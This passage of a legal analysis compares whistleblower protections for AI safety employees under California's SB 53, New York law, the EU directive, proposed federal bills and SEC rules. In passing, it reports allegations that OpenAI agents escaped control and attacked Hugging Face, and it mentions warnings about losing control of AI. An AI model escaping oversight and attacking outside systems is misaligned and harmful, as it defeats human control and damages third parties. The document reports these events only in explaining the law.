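Suppose a large developer with 60 covered employees, paid every two weeks, goes a full year without creating the channel. The penalty would be 60 × 26 × $100, or $156,000. Under a 2024 reform, 65 percent goes to the state and 35 percent to the employees, so each employee would receive $910. The penalty is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, but PAGA also lets a successful employee recover legal fees, and the reform lets a judge order the employer to correct the violation.

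PAGA bars suits over most notice and posting requirements, which probably rules out a claim that the company failed to tell employees about their rights. The employee must have personally suffered the violation and must notify the state's labour agency and the company before suing. The employer can then avoid the suit by curing the violation within 33 days, unless the Labor Code provision is on a list in PAGA. SB 53 did not add section 1107.1 to that list, so the developer in the example could probably set up its channel after receiving the notice and pay nothing. A company that expected this would have little reason to create a channel before somebody complained.

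| Duty in section 1107.1 | Who might sue without having suffered retaliation | Are PAGA penalties likely? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule or contract that blocks protected disclosures | A covered employee bound by it | Yes, unless the company cures the violation |
| Notice of rights | A covered employee who received none | No, because PAGA excludes most notice requirements |
| Anonymous channel | A covered employee at a large developer that has none | Yes, unless the company cures the violation |
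| Monthly updates | The person who made the anonymous disclosure | Yes, but suing may reveal who she is |
| Quarterly reports to officers and directors | Unclear, since employees may never learn of the failure | Doubtful |

The monthly updates are especially awkward to enforce by lawsuit. Only the person who made a disclosure knows for certain that she received no update, and she chose the channel to stay anonymous. She could ask a court to let her sue under a pseudonym, but the company may still identify her from the subject of the disclosure.

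An employee who has signed an arbitration agreement may still be able to bring a public case under PAGA. The California Supreme Court held in *Adolph v. Uber* (2023) that an employee who must arbitrate her own part of a PAGA claim can still seek penalties in court on behalf of her colleagues. An ordinary retaliation claim under the same agreement would not be public.

### What a lawsuit can reveal

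An employee's lawsuit can still help to enforce the safety duties by exposing information, starting with the complaint, which is normally public as soon as she files it. Before Devin Kim's lawyers sued xAI, few outsiders could have known of his allegation that a co-founder misrepresented a model to avoid European testing rules. Regulators can follow up such an allegation even if it plays little part in the employee's own claim. California also protects statements in court filings from defamation suits, so she can usually say more in a complaint than in an interview, though she may have to leave out or seal trade secrets. But a complaint gives only one side, and a company that settles or wins on other grounds may never have to answer it in detail.

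The next source is discovery, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The employee's lawyers would ask who decided to fire her and why. They could also ask about the missing tests, because the answer bears on whether her belief was reasonable and whether her managers had something to hide.

The company may be able to limit this by conceding that she had reasonable cause to make the report and disputing only its motive for firing her. It would then argue that its safety records are no longer relevant, and a judge might agree at least in part. The concession would do little to weaken the company's case if its main defence was that it fired her for copying files or doing poor work, and it would be most attractive to a company that had broken its framework.

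Even when the employee obtains the records, the judge will probably order both sides to keep confidential material secret. The Attorney General can still subpoena the same documents, and he could use her complaint to work out what to request. Such a complaint might have helped Bonta's lawyers, who say OpenAI answered their subpoenas mostly with public material. Documents used at trial are harder to keep secret, because a California judge needs specific reasons to seal them, but few cases reach trial.

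A report can also affect the company's legal position before anyone sues. Once officers and directors have seen an employee's report of a skipped test through the internal channel, the company will find it harder to claim SB 53's excuse for reasonable, good-faith statements the next time it tells the public that it follows its framework. Penalties also depend on the severity of the violation, and ignoring a clear warning could well make the violation more severe. Alder's researcher might therefore do more to enforce the framework by using the internal channel than by telling her manager in person.

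### Reports to the Attorney General

A covered employee can give the Attorney General evidence without suing, and a report made before she loses her job may be more useful to him than a complaint filed a year later. Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of its agents' escape in the weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Section 1107.1 would have protected an employee who reported those signs at the time, if she had reasonable cause to believe that they showed a catastrophic danger or a breach of the framework. Her report might have let the state act before the attack.

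The Institute for Law & AI doubted in January 2026 that such reports would lead to much, arguing that the Attorney General had no clear mandate to intervene where a danger broke no law and that the Office of Emergency Services had no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. Bonta's lawsuit partly addresses these doubts because he can bring a public nuisance claim without proving a breach of SB 53. If the court accepts that theory, a report of a danger that violates no safety duty could still lead to an order against the company. His office's complaint already quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI staff about losing control of AI.

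The violations employees can report depend on what the safety duties cover. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation and strengthen their cybersecurity. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one AI executive said the new requirements could help the company by raising its competitors' costs. If the Legislature adopted a monitoring duty, any employee could report a breach of it under section 1102.5. Employees like the two who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring would no longer need to find a promise about monitoring in the framework, but they still could not sue over the lack of monitoring itself.

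From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report on the disclosures he has reviewed from covered employees. The report might show whether safety staff are using the law at all, which the public record of lawsuits can't show. But it must contain only anonymised and aggregated information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or an employee's confidentiality. Since the law applies to only a few companies, even a short description of a disclosure might identify the employee who made it, so the office might publish little more than totals and broad categories.

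The totals will also omit disclosures that employees made only to a manager, a federal authority or the internal channel. The Attorney General apparently need not count reports from employees outside the safety team either, because those employees rely on section 1102.5. SB 53 doesn't require him to explain what he did about each disclosure, so legislators may not learn which ones his office investigated, if any.

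The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing a similar annual summary of critical safety incidents on the same date. That summary might omit the Hugging Face attack because the state decided that the attack fell below the reporting threshold. The Attorney General's report might also omit the attack if no covered employee told him about it.

### Confidential settlements

Most civil lawsuits end in a settlement, and employers commonly ask for silence in return for payment. Section 1107.1 limits what they can ask of a covered employee by banning contracts that block protected disclosures. The uncertainty about former employees matters here too, because most people who settle have already left. A careful company or employee's lawyer would make sure the agreement includes an exception for reports to the authorities.

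The company can still ask her not to speak to journalists, outside evaluators or the public. California's restrictions on secrecy in settlements of workplace harassment and discrimination claims do not cover claims about AI safety reports. A settlement can also require her to return the documents that support her account. If she settles before filing a complaint, the public may never learn of the dispute. If she also reported only to her manager, the Attorney General may not learn of it either.

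Companies have the most reason to settle the most revealing cases. If discovery would show that a company skipped testing its model for biological-weapons risks, it may offer the employee far more than her lost salary to settle. Her lawyer must tell her about the offer and advise her in her own interest, even if a trial would serve the public better. An engineer who has been out of work for eight months could reasonably accept.

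PAGA claims are harder to settle in private because a judge must approve the settlement and the parties must send it to the state's labour agency. An employee who could prove that her company had no anonymous reporting channel might therefore obtain a public record of that failure, while a colleague who knew about a skipped safety test could sign an agreement that kept it out of the news.

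## How New York, the European Union and federal bills would treat the same employee

Several limits on an employee's lawsuit come from how California drafted SB 53, and other legislatures have drafted their laws differently. A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A staff engineer and a freelance red-teamer test a developer's new chatbot. They find that in long conversations it sometimes tells users with diabetes to stop taking insulin, and they expect this to kill several dozen people in the first year. The company has never advertised the chatbot for medical use, and neither of them can name a law that its release would break. They show their manager the results, but he releases the chatbot on schedule. They then report the danger to the state attorney general. The company fires the engineer and ends the red-teamer's contract.

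In California, neither the engineer nor the red-teamer has a claim under SB 53. The deaths would happen one at a time, bad medical advice is not on the statute's list of dangerous conduct, and the red-teamer is not an employee. Section 1102.5 does not help them either, because they reported no violation. The engineer could try a wrongful discharge claim, but she would have to find a public policy against the dismissal in another law.

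### New York

New York would probably protect both of them. Section 740 of its Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers reports of a practice that the employee reasonably believes creates "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. According to the Institute for Law & AI, New York's protections cover significant harm to even one person. A general worry that chatbots are bad for sick people would probably be too vague, but test transcripts showing that this chatbot gives this advice should be specific enough.

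Section 740 defines "employee" to include former employees and independent contractors who are not themselves employers, so the red-teamer qualifies if he works alone but might not if he pays an assistant. An employee of an outside testing firm would have a different problem, because section 740 covers the practices "of the employer" and the dangerous practice belongs to the firm's client. California's section 1102.5 may be broader on this point.

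Unlike SB 53, New York requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to allow a reasonable time to fix the problem, before going to a public body. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. New York's list of public bodies expressly includes Congress and its individual members, while SB 53 leaves doubt about whether they are covered. Section 740 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in the dangerous practice, so the engineer could have declined to work on the release.

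Section 740's remedies are clearer than SB 53's. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay and benefits, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the violation was wilful, malicious or wanton. But section 740 lacks SB 53's rules on the burden of proof. It forbids punishment "because" of the report and gives the employer a defence if it acted on other grounds, without requiring clear and convincing evidence. An employee who had also copied company files to her laptop would therefore have a harder case in New York than a covered employee would in California. The court can also make her pay the company's legal fees if her suit had no basis in law or fact. She has two years to sue and a right to a jury, but the section does not mention arbitration.

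Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first version protected employees and contractors who reported AI safety risks, but lawmakers later removed those protections. The sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, said New York's Labor Law already covered most or all of them, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports. The law firm Davis Polk lists the lack of whistleblower protections as a notable difference from California's law.

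The final text (New York State Senate, 2026) preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so section 740 still applies. It creates no private right to sue over a breach of the act itself. As in California, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Bores was largely right about who may report and what they may report. The engineer and the red-teamer do better under a general labour law than under a statute written for AI whistleblowers. From January, New York employees will also have more violations to report, because the RAISE Act makes a large developer's framework binding. But section 740 does not give them an anonymous internal channel or let them obtain an early court order by showing reasonable cause. It also helps relatively few people, because a court would probably apply it only to people who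 work in New York, and most major AI developers are in California.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act. A directive binds governments, so a dismissed employee sues under the national law that carries it out. If the engineer and the red-teamer worked in Dublin, that would be Irish law.

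The Directive's minimum protection does not cover a danger that breaks no EU law. But the engineer is more likely to find a breach under the AI Act than under SB 53, which mostly requires a company to do what it has promised. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include foreseeable harm to public health that can spread at scale. The engineer could argue that the company failed to mitigate such a risk if it knew about the insulin advice and released the chatbot anyway.

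The company could reasonably respond that bad medical advice is not among the four risks that the EU's code of practice for these models requires every signatory to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The engineer does not have to win this argument to keep her protection, but she needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and concerned a breach that the Directive covers. The Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, so she could have reported the problem before the release.

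Member states may go further than the Directive, and in some of them she would not need the argument. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers information that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, whether or not the danger is illegal. France protects reports of a threat to the general interest.

The Directive protects a wider group than any of the American laws. It covers employees, freelancers, shareholders, job applicants, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also treats the early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation, and extends protection to companies that the whistleblower owns or works for. If a red-teamer at a testing firm reported a breach and the developer then ended the firm's contract, the firm might have a claim under the Directive but would have none under either California statute. The Directive also protects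 relatives who could face retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI regrets that SB 53 leaves them out, because in the Bay Area both spouses often work in AI and a threat to one could silence the other.

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, also opened an online tool for people with inside information about breaches of the AI Act. They can write in any official EU language and exchange messages with the Office without giving their names. The Office can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a well-documented report could cost a large company far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty.

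The Directive also protects a whistleblower who goes to the press if she reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action within the deadline, generally three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Neither SB 53 nor section 740 protects a report to a journalist.

Under the Directive, the burden of proof favours her more than it does in California. Once she shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on duly justified grounds. Under SB 53 she must first show that the report contributed to the punishment, which can be difficult if her managers put nothing in writing. The Directive also requires full compensation and interim relief, and an arbitration clause in her employment contract cannot take away these rights. The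 amount she recovers depends on national law.

The EU's generous protections do little for an engineer in San Francisco. She can send a report to the AI Office, but section 1107.1 does not list the Office as a recipient, and section 1102.5 protects only reports about American law. Anyone at xAI who wanted to tell the Office about the attempt to avoid European testing rules alleged in Devin Kim's complaint would face the same problem. If xAI fired them in California for doing so, a European court would be unlikely to help.

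### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main proposal in Congress would protect both the engineer and the red-teamer nationwide. Six senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, led by Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them for their work, not only frontier developers.

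The bill protects reports of an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, and a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It also protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that federal employees have had protection for reporting "substantial and specific" dangers for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to happen first.

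The insulin case fits this definition, but the definition treats the failure to respond to a danger as the violation, not the danger itself. When the engineer first shows her manager the results, the company has not yet failed to respond. If he fired her then, the company's lawyers could argue that she had reported no violation. A court might well reject such an unhelpful reading, but Congress could avoid the argument by protecting reports of the danger directly, as New York does.

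Under the bill, she could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, her superior or a colleague with the power to act. The bill would not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so it would not have solved the main problem for the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October.

Before going to court, she would have to complain to the Department of Labor under the procedures of the federal aviation whistleblower law. Those procedures use the contributing-factor test and require clear and convincing evidence from the employer, much as SB 53 does. They also allow the Department to order reinstatement while the case continues. If the Department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the delay is not due to her bad faith, she can take the case to federal court and have a jury.

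The bill gives the employee up to six years to sue, or three years from when she learns the relevant facts. But she must first complain to the Department, and the aviation law allows 90 days for that complaint. Unless Congress changes this, an employee who knows only about the longer deadline could miss the 90-day one and lose her claim.

The bill's remedies are the strongest of any American regime in the comparison. An employee who wins is entitled to reinstatement, twice her lost pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal fees. The engineer in the earlier example, who lost $425,000 in salary in the two years before trial, would receive $850,000. If a court also counted her lost shares as back pay, her loss would be $1,375,000, which would double to $2,750,000. The bill also bars employers from using contracts to waive these rights or force her into arbitration. California probably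 could not have banned forced arbitration itself.

Gantt argued that Congress should prioritise the AI Whistleblower Protection Act because it protects more people than SB 53, for a wider range of reports. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, shows no step after the bill's referral to that committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026. The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and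 its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### Would a federal law displace SB 53's protections?

No federal measure in force overrides SB 53's protections for employees. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 envisions lawsuits against states over "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws, as Davis Polk notes, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Grassley's bill contains nothing that overrides state law, so an employee could have rights under both. The frontier AI bills of 2026 are a greater threat to SB 53's protections because they would combine new federal rules with limits on what states may require.

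In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could displace the state laws on frontier developers. An employee could argue that section 1107.1 regulates how a company treats its staff, not how it develops models. But the section applies only to frontier developers, and a court might decide that it is preempted along with the rest of SB 53. The draft would leave in place judge-made remedies and general state laws such as section 1102.5 and New York's section 740.

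The draft's replacement, Section 113, closely follows Grassley's bill, including double back pay and the ban on forced arbitration, but it defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law and leaves out dangers that a company fails to address. It also protects any other disclosure "under" the statute for federal employees, which does cover substantial and specific dangers. A company could argue that this phrase does not protect private employees, since that statute was written for civil servants. The employee would answer that the phrase must have some effect in a section about private employers. If the company won, a safety researcher in California could lose her state protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and get no federal protection in return.

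In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has no whistleblower clause, although Obernolte's office describes it as part of the same framework as the June draft (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In August, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face attack, new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

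The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It is unclear whether "new" would exempt laws already in force. Even if it did not, SB 53's ban on retaliation should remain enforceable, because these areas concern what the developer discloses, and an employee who calls the Attorney General is not speaking for the developer. SB 53's requirement to send monthly updates to anonymous whistleblowers is more likely to be preempted, since those updates are disclosures by the company about how it handles a risk.

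The bill could still narrow the retaliation claim indirectly. If California could no longer enforce its transparency duties, reporting that a company had broken them might no longer count as reporting a violation. Section 1102.5 would protect many of these reports anyway, because it covers violations of federal law and the FRONTIER Act would itself require large developers to follow their frameworks. A covered employee could also still report a catastrophic danger under section 1107.1.

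The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 would work well together in one respect. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and SB 53 already protects covered employees who report such a risk to a federal authority. An employee in a state without a similar law could make the same report, but might have no protection if her employer found out. The bill would also give outside auditors access to a company's staff during annual audits, but it would not protect an engineer who told them about a skipped test, and section 1107.1 does not cover reports to private auditors.

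Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the bill would override some state laws, and that Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The bill's effect on section 1107.1 will depend on the new wording.

| | SB 53, section 1107.1 | New York, section 740 | EU Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) |
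|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and contractors who are not employers | Workers, freelancers, job applicants, suppliers' staff and others | Employees and contractors, past or present |
| Content | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Substantial and specific danger to the public, or any violation of law | Breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law; some countries add lawful dangers | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, breach of federal law, or security lapse |
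| Recipient | Attorney General, federal authority, superior, or covered colleague with power to act | Supervisor, or a public body, usually after telling a supervisor | Employer, national authority or AI Office; the public in some cases | Regulator, law enforcement, Congress, superior, or colleague with power to act |
| Forum | State court | State court, with a jury | National court or tribunal | Labor Department, then federal court with a jury after 180 days |
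| Remedy | Injunction and legal fees; damages disputed | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, penalty up to $10,000, punitive damages | Interim relief and full compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |
| Forced arbitration | Not barred | Not barred | Barred | Barred |

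## The SEC model: paying for tips and forbidding silence

A retaliation law helps an employee only after her employer has punished her. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, also gives her a reason to come forward. It pays people whose information leads to a successful case, and it can fine a company that tries to keep them quiet. Congress created the payments in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis.

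When an insider tells the SEC about a breach of the securities laws, the SEC alone decides whether to investigate and whether to sue. If it brings a case and the sanctions exceed $1 million, it must pay her between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects.

### From tip to payment

The safety researcher at Alder, the invented developer that skipped the biological-weapons tests its framework promised, had no claim under SB 53 because nobody punished her. Suppose Alder now sells shares to the public and claims in its prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers, that outside experts test every new model. The researcher knows this is false.

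A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous can hire a lawyer, who sends the SEC a form called a TCR, short for "tip, complaint or referral", under his own name. He keeps a copy that she has signed under penalty of perjury. The SEC's staff can question her through him without learning who she is. She could send an anonymous tip without a lawyer, but she could not then collect an award.

The staff decide whether to pursue the tip, and she cannot make them reopen it if they drop it. If they pursue it, they can subpoena Alder's test records without mentioning that anyone tipped them off.

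Suppose Alder settles two years later for $40 million. The SEC posts a notice of the case on its website, and the researcher has 90 days to apply for an award. SEC staff recommend a percentage, she may contest it, and the commissioners decide. At 20 percent, she would receive $8 million. She must reveal her identity to the SEC before it pays her, but it will not tell Alder or the public who she is. If the commissioners refuse her an award, she can appeal to a federal court, but she cannot appeal the percentage if it falls within the range.

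The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists the factors that raise or lower the award percentage. Important information and help with the investigation raise it, and reporting through the company's own channels first, which is optional, can raise it too. Waiting too long or taking part in the wrongdoing lowers it. The SEC cut eight awards for delay that year and four for involvement. It presumes the full 30 percent if the award would not exceed $5 million and the whistleblower did nothing that would lower the percentage. If Alder had paid $15 million, the researcher could have expected $4.5 million.

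In fiscal 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and issued final orders denying them to 275. It denies awards to people who came forward only after the authorities had asked them about the subject, people whose information its staff never used, and people who did not send their information to the SEC itself. Alder's researcher therefore could not collect if she had told only California's Attorney General. Someone with a very good tip can still get nothing if the wrongdoer doesn't pay. In September 2025 the SEC approved an award for someone who had identified key witnesses and documents, but it had collected no money to share.

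The SEC's rules also generally bar compliance staff and internal auditors from awards, with exceptions such as when they reported the problem inside the company and 120 days have passed. SB 53 does almost the opposite by protecting only employees responsible for managing the risk. An employee whose main job is to check that a developer follows its framework might be covered by SB 53 but have to wait before she could earn an SEC award.

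### What the SEC has paid

The SEC's whistleblower awards peaked in fiscal 2023 at almost $600 million, nearly half of it to one person, according to Hueston Hennigan's *Zaccaro and Kohli Publish Article on SEC Whistleblower Protections*. The total fell to $255 million in 2024 and about $60 million in 2025. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

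Then the awards picked up. In April 2026 one person won more than $50 million for information about a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units. As usual, the SEC named neither the person nor the company (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip*, 2026). By the end of September it had made 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026). The average award was about $2.4 million, roughly twice the 2025 average but less than half that of 2024. Smoak, writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the SEC has become stingier but still strongly supports the programme.

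Congress fixed the 10 to 30 percent range, so the SEC can't offer less without new legislation. But it decides how many cases to bring, and it has been bringing fewer. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained orders for $1.095 billion (SEC, 2026). Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reported a 22 percent drop in cases in Paul Atkins's first full fiscal year as chairman. Such numbers matter a good deal to whistleblowers, who can only be paid from cases the SEC has won or settled, though Atkins says they are not the most telling measure of enforcement. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which runs a similar programme for derivatives markets, had a record year in 2026 and awarded over $193 million, according to Phillips & Cohen (2026).

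The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, but two people sent about 12,000 of them. The remaining 15,000 or so amount to roughly 300 for each person who won an award that year. This comparison is crude because the awards were for tips from earlier years.

The SEC's report for 2025 gives no typical time from tip to payment, but several years seems normal because the agency has to investigate, win or settle, consider the claims and collect the money. Even an approved award can take a while to arrive. The SEC paid out about $170 million in fiscal 2025 but awarded only about $60 million, so around $110 million must have gone to people whose awards dated from earlier years. An engineer cannot live on the prospect of an award, which is one reason she would also want protection against losing her salary.

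### Two laws against retaliation

Federal securities law gives a whistleblower two possible claims. The older one comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It covers companies with publicly traded securities, their subsidiaries and their contractors. The newer one comes from the Dodd-Frank Act and also covers private companies.

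Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress, but Dodd-Frank protects only those who report to the SEC. Digital Realty, a data-centre company, fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. He had not told the SEC, but he sued under Dodd-Frank because he had missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC.

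The SEC has since required that the report be in writing and come before the retaliation. Once Alder's researcher has made it, Dodd-Frank also protects her if her employer punishes her for what she told her manager, even if the employer never knew she had reported to the SEC. A careful lawyer would therefore tell her to send in the form before she complains at work, or on the same day.

The two laws also differ on what she must prove about her employer's reasons. Trevor Murray wrote research for customers of the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to slant it, and UBS fired him. A jury found for him under Sarbanes-Oxley, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove UBS intended to retaliate. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court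 unanimously reversed. Murray had to show that his report contributed to his firing, but not that UBS bore him ill will. As an example of a motive without ill will, Justice Sotomayor described an employer who thinks the employee might be happier in a job without such reporting duties.

A manager who moves a safety researcher off her team because he believes it is good for her could therefore violate Sarbanes-Oxley. His lawyers would have more grounds to contest the claim under California's test, which still requires the employee to show a retaliatory motive.

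In 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's win and ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The majority thought jurors might have found against UBS over a report that could have affected the decision but didn't. In *Lawson*, the paint case, the California Supreme Court quoted with approval almost the same wording as the judge's. California's courts don't have to follow the federal ruling, but an AI developer facing a claim under section 1107.1 would probably cite it.

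| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | SB 53, section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Companies with public securities, their subsidiaries and contractors | Any | Frontier developers |
| Subject of the report | Securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, or a breach of SEC rules | A breach of securities law | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
| Is an internal report enough? | Yes | No, she must also have written to the SEC | Yes, to a superior or a covered colleague with power to act |
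| Causation | Contributing factor, without proof of ill will | "Because of" the report, which some courts read strictly | Contributing factor |
| First step | Labor Department, within 180 days | Federal court, generally within six years | State court, probably within three years |
| Lost pay | Paid once, with interest | Doubled, with interest | Disputed |
| Forced arbitration | Barred | Allowed | Not barred |

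The engineer in the earlier example, who lost $425,000 in salary before trial, could claim that amount under Sarbanes-Oxley and twice that, $850,000, under Dodd-Frank. But she might have to take the Dodd-Frank claim to a private arbitrator. An employee who qualifies under both laws can bring both claims, and her lawyer would have to weigh the doubled pay against the chance of a public trial.

The SEC can also punish retaliation. In its first such case, in 2014, the investment adviser Paradigm Capital Management paid $2.2 million to settle charges that included demoting its head trader after he reported the firm. SB 53 does not let the Attorney General seek a comparable penalty.

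### Which frontier developers are listed

At the start of 2026 Sarbanes-Oxley covered Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta, but not xAI, Anthropic or OpenAI. That changed quickly.

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An xAI engineer who reports fraud to her manager now has a federal claim if the company fires her for it. Devin Kim, whom xAI dismissed in September 2025, has no such claim because the company was still private then.

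Anthropic followed on 18 November, when the SEC declared its registration effective. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, a record offering of about $81 billion. A registered company must file regular reports with the SEC, and that duty gives its staff Sarbanes-Oxley protection.

OpenAI has taken only the first step toward going public. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration papers in June 2026 and said it had not decided when to list. Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* adds that OpenAI announced the filing because it expected a leak. It does not appear to have listed by early December. A confidential draft does not trigger Sarbanes-Oxley, so the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn probably have no claim under that law. Dodd-Frank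 would help them only if they had written to the SEC before they were dismissed, and nothing public suggests that they had.

Whether a company is publicly listed also matters to outside testers. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), which is unrelated to the paint case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. Someone at a testing firm who reports that Anthropic or SpaceX has deceived investors may therefore have a claim if the firm fires him. A freelancer would have more trouble, because the law protects employees.

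### Agreements that silence employees

SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible breach of securities law. This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to everyone, including private companies, and the SEC does not have to show that the agreement actually silenced anyone.

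In the first case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could be fired for discussing the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of no employee whom the warning had stopped. Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 in 2023 because its severance agreements required departing staff to give up any whistleblower award. JPMorgan's securities business paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements it had asked clients to sign.

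OpenAI whistleblowers relied on this rule in a complaint to the SEC in July 2024. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements banned criticism of the company without an exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive whistleblower awards. The SEC had fined Monolith for a very similar waiver the year before. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to examine all of OpenAI's contracts and fine the company for each improper one.

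Five senators then wrote to Sam Altman asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any provision that could penalise employees for raising concerns. Senator Grassley sent his own letter in August, asking among other things how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities. AIWI records both letters and notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint, and no action appears to have become public by early December 2026. The SEC keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the agreements and found nothing to pursue, or never investigated them. It generally has five years to seek a penalty, which would give it until 2029 for agreements signed in the spring of 2024.

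OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and later expanded it. The policy now states that employees may report to agencies such as the SEC. AIWI still doubts whether the policy's promise not to retaliate legally binds the company.

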